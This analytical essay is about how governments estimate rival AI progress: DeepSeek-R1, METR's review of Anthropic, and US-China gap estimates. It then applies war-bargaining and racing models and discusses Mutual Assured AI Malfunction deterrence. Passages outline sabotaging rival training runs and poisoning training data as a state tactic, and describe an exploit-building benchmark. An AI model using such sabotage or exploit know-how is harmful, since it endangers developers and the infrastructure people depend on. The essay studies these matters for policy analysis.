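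Spies can obtain information that developers do not publish, such as test results for unreleased models. AI Frontiers calls security at Western AI companies "shockingly lax" and considers Chinese companies much harder to infiltrate, partly because the Chinese state faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance. If this is right, China can learn more about American laboratories than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. The difference is smaller for finished models, because leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights.

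### What uncertain efficiency means in months

Effective compute combines something an analyst can roughly count with something the analyst can mostly only guess:

E = C × A

E is effective compute, C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that an analyst knows C exactly but can place A only within a range whose top is three times its bottom. E is then uncertain by a factor of three as well. To convert this into time, let u be the factor of uncertainty and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year:

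months of progress = 12 × log u ÷ log g

If u is 3 and g is 10, the result is 12 × 0.477, or 5.7 months. The analyst could not tell whether a rival was level with the analyst's own country or nearly six months ahead. If the chip count is also uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is 4.5 and the uncertainty rises to about eight months. Knowing the exact chip count would remove only about two of those months.

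The tenfold growth rate is an assumption. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured a similar rate for a different quantity, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It defines length by how long the tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length doubled about every 3.5 months in recent models, or roughly tenfold a year. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. At that slower rate, a threefold uncertainty would equal about 11 months of progress.

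Faster growth makes the uncertainty smaller when measured in months, but this does not help the analyst much, because the possible difference in effective compute is still threefold and there is less time to investigate it.

### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. AI Frontiers reports that R1 cost considerably less than American companies' leading models and needed much less infrastructure. The developers attributed this partly to better algorithms.

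Investors were among the most surprised. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before, and the news cut the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American AI developers also said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, inferred from this that American intelligence agencies had given no warning. That is a reasonable guess, but officials may have ignored a secret warning or been unable to mention it.

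In December 2024, DeepSeek had published the model on which it later built R1, with an account of the training, so secrecy alone does not explain the surprise. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. This total covered the final training of that model at an assumed rental price and left out earlier research and experiments, so people were wrong to compare it with an American company's total spending. R1 was good evidence that DeepSeek trained its models efficiently, but not that a company could reach the frontier of AI for a few million dollars.

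R1 did not put DeepSeek permanently level with its American rivals. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. But DeepSeek is no longer the only Chinese company analysts need to follow. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the next surprise could easily come from a company few outside China are watching.

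### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders know least about unreleased models, which may already be helping to build their successors. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

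METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

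Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of it. An outsider who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen no reason to think that progress had sped up.

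Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a rival would most like to see. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. This reason is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs companies to give it access and acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

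Even a rival that obtained the redacted pages would not have a clear picture of Anthropic's progress. METR writes that much of the evidence in them had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up by less, since people can write code much faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

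The uncertainty also grows with time. If Anthropic works at 1.3 times its old pace for a year, it makes as much progress as it once would have in 15.6 months, and at three times the pace, as much as in 36 months. The difference of about 20 months is much larger than the six months in the earlier example, even though METR had access that no foreign government could expect.

METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration". Brinsa compares it with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private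 version.

The public wording was therefore close to the truth, but a reader could not tell how close Anthropic was to two. That mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold.

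Outsiders had some clues before November. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. But this assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disputed the inference. Cold War analysts took a similar risk when they estimated bomber production from factory size.

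Many close observers still expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Someone looking only at public models could argue that capability had jumped once and otherwise improved at the same pace as before. The scores of Anthropic's internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

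Models are also becoming harder to measure, even for people with access to them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is true of the abilities most relevant to AI research. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, a better model can hardly score any higher.

### How far China is behind the United States

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from negligible to most of a year. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier by the American company OpenAI. In hacking and other cyber skills, it matched a model about four months older. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June,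 down from 9 percent in May. By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

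These estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. A percentage gap depends heavily on which tests are averaged, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
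| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

GLM-5.2 would be less than 3 points behind on an average of the first two tests, but about 29 points behind on an average of the last three. The mathematics test is now too easy for both models to show much difference between them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so Z.ai could not have trained on the questions, but outsiders cannot check them.

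Developers also choose which results to publish. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from that month, includes Moonshot's claim that K3 performed about as well as the best American models, such as Claude Fable. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

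A lag in months is easier to interpret, but the amount of progress it represents depends on how fast developers are moving. If American developers double their pace, a six-month lag represents as much progress as a year's lag did before. All these estimates also rely mainly on released models. The real gap is larger than the public one if American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer.

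tilmanr and Schaeffer think the more important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from distilling American models, spying on American companies and hiring people who have worked there. If there were less American progress to copy, Chinese developers might slow down too. A test of a finished Chinese model cannot show how much of its ability the developer could have produced alone.

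### Is quantity really easier to know than quality?

During the missile gap controversy, American analysts knew the quality of the Soviet missile better than the number deployed. With AI, a rival's computing power is often easier to estimate than the quality of its models, because a developer has to build large data centres near a power supply, where they can be seen, but can test its models indoors.

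The contrast between visible military forces and invisible AI progress holds best for a rival's unreleased models. It fails for a model with published weights, because outsiders can measure its quality more thoroughly than analysts could ever measure that of a Soviet ICBM. They have this advantage only until the developer finishes a better model.

Smuggled chips and rented computing power can make estimates of a country's total compute inaccurate, and the total does not show how a developer divides its compute. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. A foreign analyst would have even less chance of learning how a developer divides its compute.

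The difference also affects how governments could correct a mistaken estimate. Satellite photographs corrected American estimates of the missile gap in about a year because the uncertainty was about how many large objects the Soviet Union had. Algorithmic efficiency cannot be photographed, so a government that has misjudged it would need the rival's internal records, a well-placed spy or a released model to discover the error.

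### Whether an AI capability stays hidden until someone uses it

If outsiders can test a model, they may see a decisive AI capability before a state uses it, although some writers fear that it will become visible only in use. On July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The two governments learned that K3 was far behind in cyberattack ability without anyone attacking a real network.

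The assessment included ExploitBench, a public test that shows how a capability can be visible without being used. According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the test covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful program it can to exploit the flaw. It earns points for each stage, from crashing V8 to running any code it chooses. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, well above GPT-5.5 and almost three times GLM-5.2's score.

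Every flaw in the test already has a patch, so a country can let others see its model's score without giving away a secret. But a government would have good reason to hide a flaw that only it knew about and wanted to use in a future war.

A rival could know roughly how good a country's model is at hacking but have no idea how many previously unknown software flaws it has found. The Soviet missiles of 1960 were similar, in that their quality was easier to judge than their number. The comparison is imperfect because software is updated constantly, and an update may remove a flaw before anyone exploits it.

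A high test score also leaves out much of what an attack needs. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules and to gather enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. Tests like ExploitBench measure part of that expertise, but they do not show whether an attack on a real power grid would cause a blackout of ten minutes or ten days, and the attacker may not know either until it tries.

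Even a cyberattack may not reveal how capable a rival's AI is. Investigators may discover that a network was broken into but not learn whether an AI system did it, which model it was or how many other networks it could have entered. If the intruder only copies files or leaves itself a way back in, the victim may not notice.

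## Whether to wait or strike when the evidence is poor

A government that cannot tell how close a rival is to a decisive AI capability risks either waiting until the rival has it or attacking a programme that was years from success. Strategists call an attack preventive when it aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, and pre-emptive when it aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Political scientists developed theories of both mainly for armies and nuclear weapons, but the theories also help to explain how poor evidence about AI could affect a government's decision to wait or strike.

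### Why rational governments fight

Wars are expensive, so two governments that agreed on how a war would probably end could both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments so often fail to do this. In one example, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

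Fearon argues that two fully rational governments can disagree about their chances of winning a war only if they have different information. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each may hope to gain by exaggerating its strength, as Khrushchev did, or by hiding it, as China did in Korea. Statements alone therefore rarely convince a rival, and the actions that do, such as mobilising troops, often create a real risk of war.

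Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if the Russians would. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, winning would have been harder.

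Analysts with identical evidence may disagree about a rival's strength because the question is too complicated for them, which Fearon treats as a limit on rationality. If secrecy were the main cause of disagreements about strength, leaders who met unexpected toughness in a crisis would often conclude that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very commonly revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight.

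Complexity may be the bigger problem with AI, because even a model's developers may not know everything it can do. Two governments could exchange all their test results and still disagree about what the results would mean in a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, because AI "escapes easy counting" and existing tests are imprecise. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

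### Fear of a future shift in power

Fearon's other main explanation for war applies even when neither side has secrets or makes mistakes. Suppose both governments know one of them will soon be much stronger. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it promises to make only modest demands later. But nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

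In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if:

δ × w₂ − w₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here w₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and w₂ is its chance from the next period on. The declining state's cost of war, c, is relative to the value of controlling everything in dispute for one period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later.

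Suppose each period is a year and the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only 10 percent from next year (w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.9). If δ is 0.9, controlling everything forever is worth 10. With a war cost of 0.5, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5. Waiting is worth at most 1.45 to the declining state: 1 for controlling everything this year, plus 0.45 in today's terms for the small share that a much stronger rival would leave it afterward. A permanent agreement to give the declining state 70 percent would be worth 7 to it, and the rising state would also prefer this to an immediate war. But next year the rising state would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

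The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. The theory is relevant to AI because a government might fear that a rival could dominate it economically and politically without a war. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid war by limiting or giving away some of the sources of its new strength. A state could offer to cap its data centres, which a rival could check with overhead imagery, but proving that it had not discovered a more efficient training method would be much harder.

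Some scholars treat prizes that nobody can divide as a separate cause of war, but Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too. If so, anyone who believes that the winner of an AI race would take everything is partly assuming that nobody could make the winner share. Neither of Fearon's mechanisms can predict a particular war. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, they are necessary but not sufficient, and explaining why an individual war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

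### When a rival may be building in secret

The example above assumes that both sides can see the shift in power coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make and may be able to hide. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to try to finish the weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

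How closely a government must monitor its rival to deter it depends on how much the rival could gain. Suppose for simplicity that the rival expects to be attacked if the government detects its programme in time, and to succeed otherwise. If the rival would gain as much from success as it would lose from an attack, the chance of detection must be above 50 percent to deter it. If it would gain nine times as much, the chance must be above 90 percent. Deterring a rival from pursuing a capability that looks decisive therefore requires much better monitoring, but the previous section's evidence on algorithmic efficiency suggests that governments would monitor AI less well than they monitored missiles. Plans to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), have to overcome this difficulty.

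But uncertainty can also discourage war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* objects that most models of war over shifting power assume states know what shifts are coming. In its own model, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than the earlier models predict. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government that is unsure whether its rival's visible growth will continue has a reason to wait and see, while one that suspects a hidden programme may not expect to see anything until the programme has succeeded.

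### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Governments may also attack because each fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until two rational opponents fought a war that neither wanted. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to.

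In Schelling's first serious model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or hidden aggression. A side does better by holding back as long as the other's chance of such an attack is below 50 percent. If both sides are below this limit, they can see that neither has enough reason to attack, and their fears do not grow. If either side is above it, both attack at once.

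This result depends on both sides knowing those chances, which rivals who cannot measure each other's AI would struggle to do. In Schelling's model, fear builds up gradually once he adds imperfect warning systems. A system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error generally increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid accepts weaker evidence before it launches, so a false alarm is more likely to start a war. Its rival then has more to fear and may accept weaker evidence too. Depending on the numbers, this fear either levels off or keeps growing.

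Both sides would benefit from agreeing to react less quickly, but neither could easily check that the other was complying, because the most important rules are about how long leaders will wait and what evidence they will accept. Schelling suggests that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. This would make the richer side safer too, because its rival would be less likely to react to a false alarm, such as seagulls mistaken for planes.

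### A small model of the decision to strike

The following model isolates the effect of the evidence. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Striking pays if:

p × s × L > K

- p is the chance that the rival is near a decisive capability.
- s is the chance that a strike would stop it.
- L is the loss if the rival is near the capability and nobody stops it.
- K is the cost of striking, in the same units as L.

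Dividing both sides by s × L gives a threshold for p of K ÷ (s × L). If s is 0.5, L is 100 and K is 10, the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

Suppose that the government initially puts p at 5 percent. It then receives a report from a "sensor", which could be a satellite, a spy or a team that tests the rival's models. Let h be the chance that the sensor raises an alarm when the rival really is close, and f the chance that it raises one when the rival is not. After an alarm, the new value of p is:

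p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

When the sensor gives no alarm, the same formula applies with 1 − h in place of h and 1 − f in place of f. A good sensor detects 90 percent of real dangers and gives false alarms 5 percent of the time. A poor one detects 60 percent and gives false alarms 30 percent of the time.

| Evidence | New value of p | Strike if L = 100? (threshold 20%) | Strike if L = 1,000? (threshold 2%) |
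|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 5% | No | Yes |
| Good sensor, alarm | 49% | Yes | Yes |
| Good sensor, silence | 0.6% | No | No |
| Poor sensor, alarm | 9.5% | No | Yes |
| Poor sensor, silence | 2.9% | No | Yes |

When L is 100, an alarm from the poor sensor never justifies a strike. After such an alarm, the probability that the danger is real is 9.5 percent, and the threshold for striking would be 10 percent even if the strike were certain to work. An alarm from the good sensor can justify a strike, although about half of its alarms are false because real dangers are rare.

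When L is 1,000, the government would strike even if it had no sensor. Silence from the poor sensor doesn't change that, because it lowers p only to 2.9 percent, which is still above the threshold. Only silence from the good sensor gives the government a reason to wait. Weak evidence that should prevent an attack when the stakes are moderate is therefore not enough when L is this large.

Out of 1,000 similar situations, say 50 are dangerous. With L at 100, a government with the poor sensor never attacks and misses all 50 dangers. With the good sensor, it attacks correctly in 45 cases and mistakenly in about 48. Better evidence here leads to more mistaken attacks but far fewer missed dangers. With L at 1,000, the government with the poor sensor attacks every time and is wrong in 950 cases, while with the good sensor it again attacks mistakenly in only about 48.

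The starting value of p also matters, as it did when the American armed services searched for Soviet missiles. A government that began at 20 percent would move to 33 percent after an alarm from the poor sensor, enough to justify a strike even with L at 100. But if the rival had copied its model to several hidden sites and s fell to 0.1, the threshold with L at 100 would be 100 percent, and a strike could never be justified.

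L is the hardest number to defend. A government can compare a sensor's past alarms with what it later discovered, but it can't check L this way because nobody has ever observed a state gain world domination through AI. Anyone who makes L large enough can justify a strike on almost any evidence. If L is 10,000, the threshold for striking is 0.2 percent, and a strike can seem justified even when the good sensor raises no alarm. Officials who hear an argument for a strike should therefore question the claimed stakes at least as carefully as the intelligence.

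### Retaliation, delay and the rival's own reasoning

The model leaves out retaliation, which was central to Cold War deterrence. Suppose that a failed strike leads the rival to retaliate and cause damage D. Striking then pays only if:

p × s × L > K + (1 − s) × D

If L and D are both 1,000, the right side is 510 and the left side cannot exceed 500, so the government should hold back even if it is certain that the rival is close. This calculation may still understate the danger of striking, because an attack on data centres would leave a nuclear power's missiles intact, so it could retaliate even after a successful strike.

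*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks this restraint. In its account, more destructive nuclear weapons make a first strike less attractive as long as the other side can hit back. But it assumes that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser in every field, leaving no credible second strike, so a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, but also cite Fearon's more recent argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods. The threat of retaliation would remain until an AI system could disarm a nuclear power.

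The model also treats the choice as now or never, although a government can often wait for better evidence. If L is 1,000 and the poor sensor is silent, an immediate strike has an expected net value of about 4.6. Waiting a month for a report from the good sensor, and striking only after an alarm, would have an expected value of about 12.4 if the strike would work just as well a month later. Waiting is still better unless there is at least a 59 percent chance that a rival who really is close would become impossible to stop during that month. This calculation assumes that the two sensors make independent errors, but it shows that a result above the threshold is not enough to justify an immediate attack.

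More seriously, the model omits the rival's own reasoning and treats p as fixed whatever the government does. A rival that expects an attack may hide its project, spread it over more sites, hurry or strike first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In Root's model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the main equilibrium is mutual sabotage, in which neither side gains by changing course alone. Possible "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes make the competition less stable. Root finds that shared dangers such as misuse or a loss of control over AI could create conditions for cooperation.

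Governments also have options between striking and doing nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. The declining state can adopt limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state already knows that the goals are incompatible. For AI, containment might mean restricting chip exports while watching how the rival responds.

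The rising state can also try to lower its rival's estimate of L. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States could decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if AI made it able to. It argues that more confidence in American restraint might be enough to keep adversaries from starting a preventive war, though it does not claim that this is the best option. In the strike model, lowering a rival's estimate of L from 1,000 to 100 would raise the rival's threshold for striking from 2 to 20 percent. The obvious difficulty is Fearon's commitment problem, because the United States would make the promise before it had the power to break it.

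### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) find that teams racing to build a powerful AI may take greater risks when they know more about their own and each other's progress. This seems to conflict with the case for better sensors. The teams in their model cannot attack anyone and choose only how much safety to give up to win.

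Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, m. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When m is larger, capability has more effect on who wins, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

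Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) and maximum capability (m) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, m = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, m = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, from full precautions with a long lead to almost none with a very short one. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety in the hope of catching up, while a strong team can be more careful. The winner is then likely to be reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare when m is large.

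More knowledge does not always raise the risk. A team normally knows something about itself, so intelligence about its rival moves it from the third column of the table to the fourth. This raises the risk when enmity is high, but in the last row it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. In the safest column, teams do not know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It fits today's leading developers less well, since they can test their models and follow their own progress.

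The model also makes the strong assumptions that each team sets its safety level once, all teams feel the same enmity, and nobody can steal a rival's work. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the model does not explain why countries invest in the race at all. In their RAND model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and both tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. But both countries have the same information and the same beliefs about the benefits and risks, so this model cannot show what would happen if one misjudged the other.

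Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model races between states whose capabilities are unknown, private or public. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and have more reason to cut safety, so information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the model, races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

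A state that knows it is behind may still be cautious. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a less advanced state does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is less reassuring. Its players' choices depended on their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and who gained momentum in the first round. These findings came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The experiment varied only the maximum risk that players faced, so it cannot show whether they would have been more careful without knowing their position.

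### Mistaken attacks and neglected safety

The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. In the strike model, a government decides whether to attack, and better evidence can stop it from attacking a rival that was never close. In the race model, a developer decides how much safety to give up, and news of a close rival gives it a reason to give up more.

The same piece of intelligence can affect both the decision to attack and the decision about how long to test for safety. Suppose that Washington fears a secret Chinese project is about to produce a decisive capability, and then learns that the project is a month behind its American counterpart and that neither is close to success. The case for an attack becomes much weaker. But American developers who hear the news may shorten their safety tests, because a delay of a few weeks could erase most of their lead. If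 the American lead turned out to be two years, the news would weaken the case for an attack and also reduce the pressure to shorten the tests.

Knowledge is most valuable when a government would otherwise attack on weak evidence. With L at 1,000, the good sensor prevented about 900 mistaken attacks in 1,000 cases, a benefit that could easily outweigh some loss of safety in the race. If fear of retaliation already rules out an attack, the sensor has no mistaken attacks to prevent, and its effect on the race matters more.

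Inspectors could confirm that a country's models were below a specified level of skill in cyberattack but keep the exact scores private. This would help a rival decide whether to strike, and it would reveal less about who was ahead than publishing the scores. An agreement on minimum safety tests could address the other danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to escape a race to the bottom. But inspectors can test only the models they know about, and the model most likely to provoke an attack is a secret one.

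## Whether AI deterrence can rest on mutual observation

Some strategists hope that the threat of an attack could keep the peace between AI powers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argue that any state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can stop states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM can work only if governments see enough of each other's progress to know when to carry out the threat and when to hold back.

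### What MAIM assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the only state with superintelligence might overpower all the others, and that a state that lost control of a superintelligence might endanger everyone. They expect rivals to treat both dangers as threats to their survival and to act before a state finishes building superintelligence.

Rivals would first spy to learn what to attack. Insiders could then tamper with training data, or hackers could quietly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If this failed, attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centres are higher on this "escalation ladder", and threats against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think a state could not easily protect its project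 by building the data centre underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could interfere with it.

Most of these premises require governments to see something of each other's work.

| Premise | What a government must be able to see |
|---|---|
| One state's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival | Nothing about a rival's current progress |
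| Rivals will notice a dangerous project in time | How close the project is to superintelligence |
| Rivals can disable it | Where the developers work, and whether an attack has stopped them |
| Rivals are willing to disable it | Whether the project is dangerous or an ordinary commercial service |
| Each state expects this and holds back | That its rivals are watching and ready to act |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival thinks its project too dangerous, so the most nervous or worst-informed rival decides whether there is an attack. Suppose three rivals watch a harmless project and each has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm that year is about 14 percent.

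The proposal includes several ways to reduce such mistakes. States would agree on what each step of the ladder means, build large data centres away from cities, and leave them unfortified, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. The threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow unarmed observation flights over their territory.

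Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough probabilities for a scenario in which China threatens an American project. It estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, it estimates a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The 70 percent partly reflects Delaney's confidence that China would notice American progress in time. If poor visibility cut it in half, the chance of all three would be about 13 percent.

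### Whether governments could see enough in time

In an August 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold raised four objections to MAIM's reliance on observation. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published a reply to several critics the following month.

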